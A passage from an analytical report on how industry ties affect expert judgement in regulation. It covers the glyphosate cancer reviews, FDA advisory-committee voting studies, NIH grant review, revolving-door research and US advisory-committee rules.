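The test is also weak evidence of whether Boeing's engineers can judge a new design, because an aircraft can match its approved design and still be dangerous, as the MAX was with its original software. Final certificates can catch aircraft that don't match their approved design, but they had failed at that too. Before the first crash, Boeing delivered about 200 MAX aircraft on which a required warning of disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017, and a delegated engineer had agreed to delay the repair until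 2020.

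## Glyphosate: cancer reviews with and without industry's data and experts

While Boeing's delegated engineers judged the safety of their own employer's design, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), lets companies observe its reviews but gives them no part in the decision. In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Pesticide regulators in the European Union and the United States, which rely heavily on studies that manufacturers pay for, have concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer.

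Monsanto developed glyphosate as the active ingredient of Roundup, and the German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link* reports that a judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement of Roundup claims in November 2026. That summer, the US Supreme Court had ruled that Bayer could not be liable for failing to warn of a cancer risk when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly maintained that glyphosate was safe. Bayer therefore has a large financial interest in the EPA's scientific opinion.

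### Who may do what at the cancer agency

IARC convenes a new working group for each review. Everyone who attends must declare their employment, consulting, research funding and other financial interests, and the agency checks the declarations again when the meeting opens. IARC's *List of Participants* (2015) sets out the rules for the glyphosate meeting, held in Lyon from 3 to 10 March.

| Role | Who fills it | What they do | What they may not do |
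|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Scientists serving as individuals | Write the review and decide the classification | Represent their employer |
| Invited specialist | Someone with important knowledge and a conflict of interest | Help review the evidence | Chair the meeting or a subgroup, draft text on cancer data, or take part in the evaluation |
| Agency representative | Staff of national and international health agencies | Attend | Draft text or take part in the evaluation |
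| Observer | People sent by companies, universities and others | Attend | Chair, draft any text, take part in the evaluation, lobby participants, contact them beforehand, or give them written material, meals or favours |

The agency listed 18 members, two of whom could not attend. Most came from universities and public bodies. Two worked for the EPA, though only one attended, and another worked for the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). None of the three represented their agency. Three of the six observers came from the pesticide industry, including one who observed for Monsanto.

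Portier, the only invited specialist in 2015, describes members as having no real or apparent conflicts of interest, but in practice IARC tolerated small ones. One of the two absent members had accepted travel and other support, averaging less than $2,000 a year, for meetings that the chemical industry sponsored.

*Guidelines for Observers*, which IARC wrote for a sister programme, explains that IARC admits observers because they can help ensure that a meeting considers all the published information and scientific perspectives. But a company toxicologist who thought the members had misread a study had very little opportunity to argue the point. The American Chemistry Council (2018), the US chemical industry's trade association, asked IARC to consider experts from all sectors as members, subject to strict conflict rules. IARC did not open membership to industry, and it was still recruiting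 members to serve as individual scientists when it reviewed atrazine and two other pesticides in late 2025.

### How European regulators get their evidence

In the European Union, a manufacturer must run and pay for a prescribed set of safety tests, then submit a dossier summarising these tests and the published research. The authorities review the dossier but do no experiments themselves. For glyphosate, a coalition of companies called the Glyphosate Task Force submitted the dossier. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the draft assessment of health effects, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the other member states then reviewed.

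So no company employee had a vote in the European process either. Industry influenced it earlier, through the tests and the dossier's account of other researchers' findings.

### What each body concluded

| Body | Question | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer? | Public sources, about 1,000 of them before screening | Probably carcinogenic |
| BfR and EFSA, 2015 | Can it cause cancer, and is its use safe? | The companies' dossier and published studies | Should not be classed as carcinogenic |
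| ECHA, 2017 | Can it cause cancer? | A further BfR report, public comments, ECHA's own statistical and epidemiological work | Should not be classed as carcinogenic |
| EPA, 2017 | Is there a risk at the levels people meet in food, water and home use? | Company studies and published research | No risks of concern, including cancer |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 2026 | Can it cause cancer? | Existing studies of people and animals | A link cannot be ruled out |

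IARC found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, sufficient evidence that it does in animals, and strong evidence that it can damage genetic material. The human evidence mostly concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in people who worked with the weedkiller.

"Probably carcinogenic" is the second-highest of IARC's five categories. It contained 81 agents in April 2017, compared with 120 in the top category and one in the lowest, "probably not carcinogenic", according to slides by Guyton (2017), the IARC scientist responsible for the glyphosate review. The categories describe the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer at some dose. They don't estimate how many cancers it causes, which also depends on how much of it people absorb.

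The name of the series probably didn't help readers understand this. In 2015, IARC published its reviews as evaluations of carcinogenic "risks". In IARC's *List of Participants* (2025) for the atrazine meeting, the series title referred instead to identifying carcinogenic "hazards".

Part of the disagreement is therefore only apparent, because IARC's 2015 finding and the EPA's 2017 finding on food, water and home use could both be right. Glyphosate could cause cancer in people who spray it for decades and still pose a negligible risk to someone who eats traces of it in bread.

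But this doesn't explain why IARC and ECHA disagreed. ECHA classifies chemicals by their inherent hazards, so it was answering almost the same question as IARC. BfR also concluded that glyphosate should not be classed as carcinogenic, as did a joint panel on pesticide residues from the UN's food agency and the WHO, IARC's parent organization.

### Five mouse studies

The other common explanation is that the regulators had more data. IARC uses only evidence that is available to independent scientists, whereas many regulators rely mainly on company studies that outsiders cannot read. The companies' dossier contained 12 long-term cancer studies, seven on rats and five on mice. IARC did not consider the unpublished studies. This is a weakness of its design, because leaving out animal studies that found no extra tumours can make a substance look more dangerous than it is.

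However, the missing studies don't clearly favour the companies. *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019) traces how BfR's view of the mouse data changed. In one 2009 study, malignant lymphoma occurred in none of the untreated mice, and in one, two and five mice at the low, middle and high doses. The companies reported that the study showed no cancers due to glyphosate. In the draft it released for public comment in 2014, BfR agreed that lymphomas had not increased, although another volume of its report had mentioned these figures.

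In March 2015, shortly after IARC announced its classification, BfR changed this to a weak increase that was not statistically significant. That summer, after reviewing IARC's full report and reanalysing the company studies, it accepted that the increase was significant. Across the five mouse studies, it confirmed eight significant increases in tumours with dose. It had missed seven of them because it had relied on the companies' statistics, and the companies had not applied the test recommended in international guidelines.

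BfR then decided that all eight were due to chance, so its conclusion stayed the same. Chance is a possible explanation. If analysts checked 20 kinds of tumour in male and female mice across five studies, they would run 200 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about ten could look significant even if glyphosate were harmless. But chance would probably scatter the results across many kinds of tumour, and these eight involved only three. Lymphomas rose in three studies, kidney tumours in three, and a cancer of the blood vessels in two.

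The clustering isn't decisive, because tumours that are common in untreated mice are more likely to reach the threshold by chance than rare ones, which seldom do. In its own defence, IARC makes the related argument that a rare tumour can be important evidence of cause and effect, even if it appears only at high doses.

IARC found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals in two company mouse studies that BfR had first cited as evidence of safety. The two bodies weighed the same results differently. Both had these two studies, so the extra studies can't explain the disagreement. The distinction between hazard and risk can't explain it either, because both bodies were asking whether glyphosate had caused the tumours.

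It is harder to say how much of this comes from staffing. Neither body gave company employees a vote, and IARC's voting members included staff from two agencies that came to the opposite conclusion, so a scientist's employer clearly didn't decide their view. Who sat on the panels probably matters less than the fact that BfR's officials began with the companies' interpretation of the results, while IARC's members had to write their own.

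### Text copied from the companies' dossier

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden measured how much of BfR's report came from the dossier. They used software to find matching passages, then read them to decide whether BfR had made their source clear.

| Part of the German report | Copied from the dossier | Judged to be plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| BfR on companies' own health studies | 81.4% | None |
| BfR on published health studies | 72.8% | 50.1% |
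| Environment agency on published environmental studies | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Including the introductions and reference lists, about 70% of BfR's volume on health effects came from the companies.

The highest figure is the least troubling because BfR had announced that it would reproduce the companies' summaries of their own studies, and it added its comments separately in italics. It did neither for published research. The dossier had graded 58 published studies for reliability, and BfR copied every grade and justification word for word. It also copied the companies' description of how they had assessed the literature and presented it as the official method. Where the dossier had named two Monsanto scientists as the source of a critique, BfR replaced that attribution with "Additional comments".

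The companies had graded every study that linked glyphosate to a higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma as "not reliable" in the dossier. BfR adopted these grades and so dismissed the main human evidence behind IARC's classification. The epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser later told the German parliament that the official report misrepresented the studies, and accused BfR of falsification. He apparently did not realise that the companies had written the passages he was criticising.

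Hans-Joachim Klimisch of the chemical company BASF published the grading scale with colleagues in 1997. It reserves the top grade for studies that follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules designed to prevent fraud in company testing. Academic researchers usually don't work under these rules, so their studies rarely qualify. The scale gave industry some influence over assessments it had no part in, as did the fire-risk method that the power companies helped to write.

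BfR's *Glyphosate assessment*, a 2017 press release answering an earlier version of the charge, calls the copying standard practice. According to BfR, its experts checked the original studies, deleted statements they found false or unsound, and saw no reason to rewrite a correct summary. It also objected that the copied report was only preparatory, and that BfR's August 2015 review of IARC's findings had become the main basis for the European cancer assessment.

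The second point has some merit, because that review did correct the mouse statistics. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden argue that copying clearly influenced BfR's conclusion, but BfR kept that conclusion after making the correction. Their percentages also show only where the text came from, and copied text can be true. Still, BfR corrected its statistics only after IARC had contradicted it. If no other body had reviewed glyphosate, the companies' error might have remained in the official assessment.

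The study calls for some caution because members of the European Parliament from socialist, green and left-wing groups commissioned it, and Burtscher-Schaden works for an environmental campaign group. The copying figures are fairly safe from bias, since anyone can repeat the comparison. Deciding what counts as plagiarism leaves more room for bias, although two outside experts checked samples.

The German environment agency reviewed published studies for the same official report and described its methods and grades in its own words, so a regulator can work within the European system without copying the applicants' judgements. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden consider it plausible that BfR copied because it had less time for each study or less of the necessary expertise. The German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk also found unattributed copying in 15 of the 25 other European pesticide assessments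 it examined.

### The retracted review

Monsanto had also helped shape the published literature. In 2000 the toxicologists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. In an email made public through a court case in 2017, a Monsanto employee suggested that the company write another paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

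The journal did not act until 2025, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to retract the paper. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the editor retracted it because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being credited as authors, and because its conclusion on cancer relied on the company's unpublished studies although other studies existed. Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. Williams's college had earlier found no evidence that Williams broke its ghostwriting rules.

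In July 2026, 66 scientists called for the journal to reverse its retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal had found no scientific error. The studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have supplied them, and the review had disclosed their absence. They add that regulators with access to all the studies later reached similar conclusions, and that EFSA had said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

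These are fair arguments about whether glyphosate is safe, but weaker as a defence of the paper, because hidden authorship misleads readers even when the science is sound. A regulator that received Monsanto's view in the dossier and then found it confirmed in an apparently independent review would have counted the same opinion twice. Kaurov and Oreskes (Undark, 2025) report that one Monsanto employee hoped the review would become "the" reference on glyphosate's safety.

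Some of the evidence that Borgert and colleagues cite as confirmation also has industry links. They rely partly on a 2015 paper in which the toxicologist Helmut Greim and colleagues examined 14 long-term rodent studies and found no evidence that glyphosate caused cancer. One named co-author was a Monsanto employee. Another, Christian Strupp, worked for a glyphosate manufacturer and had attended IARC's 2015 meeting as an industry observer. Greim also signed the call to reverse the retraction.

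Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher is investigating the Greim paper and a 2013 review of studies on genetic damage, written by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Strupp stands by the Greim paper, and Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 review. Kier had also written the review of genetic damage in the companies' dossier. BfR copied almost all of that text into its own report and left out Kier's name.

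### Conflicts on the cancer agency's side

Critics of IARC argue that its rules kept out one kind of bias but let in another. Their main example is Portier, a retired US government scientist who received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. In November 2015 he led an open letter attacking the European assessment, and he later testified as an expert for people suing Monsanto.

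IARC had disclosed the salary and treated it as a conflict of interest. Under its rules, Portier could not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation, which rebuts the charge that a campaigner voted on glyphosate. He could still have influenced the result, since a respected specialist in the room can persuade people who do vote. Kwak's work on status suggests that this could happen without anyone noticing. IARC's rules are stricter for industry observers, who may not lobby the members or give them written material.

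The rules for the meeting also don't cover the choice of what to review. Genetic Literacy Project's *Weaponized incompetence* (2024), a strongly partisan attack on IARC, points out that the agency's March 2014 call for experts already named all five pesticides on the agenda. Its advisory group recommended two of them as high priorities only in April. This is a reasonable complaint about procedure but little evidence that the meeting's members misjudged glyphosate a year later.

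In a 2016 briefing for its governing council, IARC said the pesticide trade association CropLife had misrepresented the agency and falsely accused one of its scientists of bias. CropLife had also lobbied the EPA about who should sit on an outside panel reviewing glyphosate. In October 2017, Reuters reported that IARC had edited findings of no cancer out of its review. IARC said the claims were false.

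People on both sides of the dispute have had a financial stake in it. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for the two further retractions, has been an expert witness for plaintiffs. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, was on a legal team that won a Roundup case in 2018, and later requested the NIH studies that appeared in November 2026.

The NIH scientists reanalysed existing research and found a positive but inconsistent link between glyphosate weedkillers and some blood cancers in people. GeekWeek's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi* reports that they also found signs of several kinds of cancer in rodents. These findings are closer to IARC's view than to the EPA's, which suggests that government scientists can also read the evidence as IARC did, although a health secretary with a known position had asked for the work.

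The EPA also faces pressure from the other side, because President Trump signed an order in February 2026 treating glyphosate production as important to national security. The agency has to reconsider glyphosate's risk to human health because a court struck down that part of its earlier assessment in 2022. National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) reports that the EPA agreed in September 2026 to set up a joint working group with government health scientists. The health scientists can identify gaps and contribute research, but the EPA alone will decide how much weight to give that research.

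## Drug committees and grant panels: measuring bias and expertise

The drug committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow a fairer test of how much ties to industry affect an expert's judgement than the glyphosate dispute does. Members with and without ties to drug companies hear the same evidence and vote on the same question, and the FDA publishes the transcripts. The glyphosate panels that disagreed also differed in their evidence and methods, so their disagreement doesn't show the effect of industry ties.

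The FDA has more than 30 committees of outside experts, according to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The committees often vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Members must disclose investments, consulting fees and similar interests. If a member has a conflict of interest, the FDA can exclude them from the meeting or grant a waiver that lets them take part.

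### Votes with and without the conflicted members

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined records of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of them. For 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, they recalculated the result without the conflicted voters. Excluding these voters changed no outcomes, but it made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight.

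That imbalance is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose a committee backs a drug by eight votes to four, and three of the 12 voters have conflicts of interest. Even if those three split two to one in favor, the same proportion as everyone else, removing them cuts the margin from four votes to three. Most of these drugs probably had majority support, so removing almost any group of voters would have tended to shrink the margin.

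The finding that no result changed also leaves out the best-known case. In 2005 a committee considered whether three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers were too dangerous to sell. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market. The meeting took place after the study period, and Lurie and colleagues would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had not classed it as a meeting about specific products.

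Lurie's team worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for not disclosing enough about committee members' finances. Their main problem, however, was a shortage of data, because comparing individual voters works only at meetings where members disagreed and some had conflicts of interest. Only 11 such meetings involved ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review.

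In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, and separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014) notes that an earlier study for the FDA had found no significant link between ties and votes.

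The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers 5,719 votes at 316 meetings over much the same period. Removing every conflicted member would have changed five results, two of them against the drug and three in its favour. According to Zuckerman's *FDA Panels*, the institute's board included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, and its money came from a former head of a drug company.

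| Study | Members' ties | Votes for the drug, compared with members without such ties | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Any company | 10% more likely | Yes |
| Lurie and colleagues | A competitor | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Lurie and colleagues | The sponsor | 26% less likely | No |
| Pham-Kanter | Only the sponsor | Odds 49% higher | Yes |
| Pham-Kanter | Only the sponsor, on its advisory board | Odds about five times as high | Yes |
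| Pham-Kanter | The sponsor and its competitors | Odds 16% higher | No |
| Searle Civil Justice Institute | Any company (experts only) | 64.2% against 62.6% | No |

Differences in odds sound larger than the corresponding differences in votes. If 60 out of 100 members without ties would vote for a drug, odds 49% higher mean that about 69 out of 100 would. Among members of the sponsor's advisory board, about 88 out of 100 would.

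These results are more consistent than they seem. In the Searle data for 2002 to 2012, 89% of conflicts of interest involved a competitor and about a quarter involved the sponsor, with some involving both. A study that counts all ties alike therefore mostly measures ties to competitors, and could easily miss a bias among the few members who worked only for the sponsor.

Pham-Kanter's study has a different weakness. It can't show why those members voted as they did. A doctor may join a company's advisory board because they already think well of its drug, or may come to know the drug better than the rest of the committee does. In either case, the doctor might have voted the same way without the money.

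### What this means for choosing experts

A committee member who works only for the sponsor has one client, and that client wants approval. If the member also works for competitors, some clients may prefer rejection, and losing any one of them matters less. The number of companies that pay an expert is therefore a poor guide to bias, and may partly reflect how good the expert is. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that excluding experts by a simple tally of ties would lose "some good along with the bad". On this evidence, an agency that has to exclude someone should start with people whose only tie is to the company under review.

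That advice also applies to a study of a single plant or aircraft, where an engineer who has worked for several operators is probably a safer choice than one who has always worked for the owner. It applies poorly to a study of a whole technology, because competitors can share an interest in the result. Rival drug companies can want opposite results from a vote, but stricter rules for every reactor cost all the reactor owners money. An engineer who consults for all of them has no client who would welcome a finding that leads to such rules. The glyphosate manufacturers submitted a joint dossier although they were competitors.

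Lurie and colleagues found higher support for a drug among members with ties to its competitors. Money doesn't easily explain this, since a company usually gains when a rival's drug fails. They suggest that any industry tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry, which would be closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to a conflict of interest. But Pham-Kanter found no such bias in a larger sample, so the effect may not be real.

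### What happened when Congress limited waivers

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can deprive a committee of expertise it needs, and vote counts don't measure that loss. In 2005, a committee that had to judge whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart met without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts, and the opposite link using a broader one. In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant. The average expertise of committee members then dropped sharply, and votes for approval rose, which Cooper and Golec say is the reverse of what the law's supporters would have expected.

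The drop in expertise is a serious warning, although comparing the years before and after a law can't rule out other causes. The rise in approvals is harder to interpret. Companies may have submitted better drugs, and a vote for approval isn't a mistake unless the drug turns out to be unsafe or ineffective.

The FDA also did not have to lose so much expertise. GAO reported in 2008 that FDA staff and former members broadly agreed that the agency and the companies wanted the same experts. GAO still thought a wider search might have helped, because the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth to find candidates. In Lurie and colleagues' data, seven of the 16 committees had kept their share of conflicted participants to 20% or less before the cap existed.

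Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but they stayed rare. GAO reported in 2026 that between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants received them each year from 2015 to 2024. For 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, the FDA issued 496 invitations, excluded members 15 times and granted one waiver, to someone who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The public can't easily tell whether such decisions are consistent, because the FDA withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

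In April 2025 the head of the FDA announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from the committees wherever the law allowed. These representatives had no vote, so removing them can't directly change the result of a vote, but the committees lose people who could correct factual mistakes during the discussion.

Less visible ties remain among the patient and consumer representatives who sit on most committees and are supposed to speak for the public. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) checked who funded the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active. At 38% of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11% of the meetings, the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Both figures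 are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed a group had no such donors if they could not find any. They did not test whether these ties affected votes. The Searle study had found that patient representatives with conflicts backed drugs 86% of the time, against 68% for those without, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Separating bias from expertise

The drug studies measure how people vote, but not who was right. The economist Danielle Li measured both in grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score proposals for medical research. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, used 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the agency's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average.

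Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. A close reviewer may favour the applicant because they like their own field, or may simply be better at telling whether the proposal is good. These two effects leave different traces. Bias raises the chance of funding for good and bad proposals alike. Expertise raises it for good proposals and lowers it for bad ones. The following figures are invented:

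| Committee | Weak proposal funded | Strong proposal funded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close reviewer | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Close reviewer with bias only | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Close reviewer with expertise only | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Close reviewer with both | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

In simplified form, Li fitted this equation to the real data:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (closeness × quality)

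The term c measures bias, because it applies regardless of a proposal's quality. The term d measures expertise, because it shows how much more strongly funding depends on quality when a reviewer is close. If weak proposals have a quality of −1 and strong ones +1, the last row of the table corresponds to a = 25 and b = c = d = 5.

To use the equation, Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected proposals. Applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research they proposed, and tended to publish it whether or not they got the money. Li matched each proposal to the applicant's papers on the same topic from around the time of the review, and counted how often other scientists later cited them. Li excluded papers published more than a year after the review, because the grant might have paid for them.

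Another difficulty was that the scientists reviewers cite may be better than those they don't. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers. Some of these reviewers were permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and others were temporary. Both groups had similar qualifications, but the permanent members had more influence. If applicants cited by more permanent members did better, the likely reason was the reviewers' influence and not the applicants' talent.

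Each additional permanent panel member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Close reviewers were biased in favour of their own field, but they were also better judges of it. The link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants with at least one close permanent member.

Li then estimated the effect of committees treating these applicants as if no influential member were close to them, which removes both the bias and the expertise. The quality of the funded research, measured by publications and citations, would fall by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss at around 3% in the published version of the study. In that version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that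 the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

So the study is an argument against automatically excluding close experts, but not a strong one, because an agency might reasonably accept a 3% loss to gain public trust. The estimate also leaves out some of the harm bias does. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li pointed out to Love that researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work and applications.

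The study's main weakness is that it measures quality by citations. Scientists often cite colleagues because they are well known, and well-known scientists are also more likely to have close reviewers. Favouritism towards them would then look like good judgement, and Li would have underestimated the bias. Close reviewers also don't always favour their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) refers to a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own work.

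Li's paper also contains a simple model of advice that is relevant to industry engineers. A reviewer recommends a proposal and the committee decides. If the reviewer is only slightly biased, the committee should follow the recommendation because the reviewer knows more. Above a certain level of bias, the committee should ignore the recommendation, even though it then loses the reviewer's knowledge.

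The model assumes that nobody can verify what the reviewer says. That is roughly true of an engineer's estimate of how likely a flood is, but others can check a report that a drain backs up. This is another reason to rely on industry engineers more for listing hazards than for rating them.

### Officials who later join the industry

Ties to a future employer can matter as much as ties to a current one. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied US patent examiners, many of whom leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file patent applications. It linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

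Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8 to 12 percentage points when the overall grant rate was 63%. The patents they granted to these firms received 21% to 27% fewer citations than others, which suggests the examiners had lowered their standards.

Several findings count against the alternative explanation that examiners joined firms because the firms' applications were good. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms near their future employer, where they might have hoped to work, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Those who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Some of the effect could still come from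 personal preferences that the data don't capture.

Evidence from financial regulators points in the other direction. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe a 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US financial law. Law firms that defend companies against the commission tended to hire its tougher lawyers, so a lawyer who wants such a job has a reason to show skill by winning cases. Studies of bank examiners have also tended to find no evidence of capture.

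Both patterns could hold at once. The study of the commission's lawyers did not look at how they treated the firms that later hired them, so a lawyer could have been tough in general but lenient towards a future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect such leniency because they compared how the same examiner treated different firms. As in Pham-Kanter's study, the bias appears where someone has a reason to please one particular company, and a general link to the industry is a much weaker predictor.

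Tabakovic and Wollmann don't recommend banning such moves. A ban could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder. Their data can't show whether these benefits outweigh the bias.

A newer count suggests that the size of the problem varies widely between agencies. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo looked up 6,430 directors and senior executives of the largest US companies and found that 495 had come from government, mostly from outside their company's own sector (summarised in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Many came from the military and the Federal Reserve, but few or none from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. This is weak evidence about engineers, who usually move into jobs well below board level, and the count doesn't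 measure whether anyone's decisions changed.

### From votes and grants to accident analysis

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of engineers who work on risk studies, so applying these findings to them is an extrapolation. The engineers in the earlier cases had stronger ties to industry than most of the experts in this section. A drug committee member might earn consulting fees from a sponsor, while a Boeing engineer depended on Boeing for a salary and a career. Li's reviewers had no employer with money at stake and were still biased. The engineers probably also had a larger advantage in knowledge. A grant reviewer can learn a neighbouring field by reading, but outsiders could not have read about the slow simulator response, which Boeing kept in internal documents. Engineers may therefore bring both more bias and more expertise, and we can't tell from these studies which difference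 is larger.

These studies also provide almost no evidence about finding hazards. Drug committees discuss evidence that the company and the FDA have already assembled, and grant reviewers score proposals that other people wrote. If industry engineers are most useful for noticing hazards that nobody else has thought of, none of this research measures their main contribution.

A small bias could also matter much more in a probabilistic risk assessment than in a committee vote. On a committee of 13, one biased member has only one vote, which helps explain why removing members with conflicts of interest rarely changed a result. In a risk assessment, if one engineer underestimates a pump's failure rate, that lowers the estimated risk of every chain of failures that includes the pump, however many impartial people worked on the rest.

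An experiment on engineers looks feasible. Researchers could choose equipment with long failure records and ask engineers from the operator and from outside to estimate how often each part fails, without showing them the records. They could tell a random half of each group that a regulator will use the estimates to decide on expensive changes, and tell the other half that the estimates are for planning maintenance. The difference between the two halves' estimates would measure bias, and how close the maintenance half came to the recorded failure rates would measure expertise.

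## Rules that govern industry experts in public studies

Nobody has run such an experiment, so governments manage industry experts with general rules about who may advise them and on what terms. Experts can bias a study because of money they hold or earn now, a job they hope to get later, or an outlook they share with their industry. Industry can also influence a study's scope, or the summary that most people read. The American rules deal fairly well with current financial interests and much less well with the other influences.

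### Advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the President or an agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) puts the number of such committees at 1,021 in the 2023 financial year. They included the FDA's drug committees and the President's science council. According to ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, one aim of the Act is to limit the influence of special interests.

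Before a committee meets, the agency must file a charter that defines its task. The agency must announce the meetings, normally hold them in public, and let people inspect the records. The committee can only advise officials, who make the decisions. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". An agency that chooses to set up a committee must also send a plan for achieving this balance to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system.

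The balance rule is one of the few that address a shared outlook, but the Act doesn't define which points of view count. On a committee about reactor safety, an engineer from a reactor maker and one from a power company could count as representing two points of view, even though stricter safety rules would cost both employers money. Some courts have declined to rule on whether a committee is balanced because the Act gives them no clear standard.

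There are also ways around the Act. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) explains that none of the Act's requirements apply to a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee, because it is not itself an advisory committee. Committee members may also meet in private to analyse evidence and draft papers for the full committee. A subcommittee's meetings must be open if the parent committee adopts its advice without discussion, but the parent committee could avoid this by discussing a long risk study for one afternoon before approving it. A private and possibly unbalanced group would already have chosen and rated the hazards.

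Agencies can also avoid the Act by using contractors. If an agency did not set up a group itself, the Act applies only if the government manages or controls the group. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a panel that a contractor had assembled to review the Environmental Protection Agency's work on benzene, although the agency had paid for the review. The Act also exempts groups whose members give individual advice, so an agency could meet with a dozen industry engineers at once and ask each for an opinion, as long as it did not ask for a joint one.

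### The financial-conflict law and its waivers

Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. The law also counts the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. It covers decisions about particular companies or an identifiable group of them, such as reactor owners, but not very broad policy.

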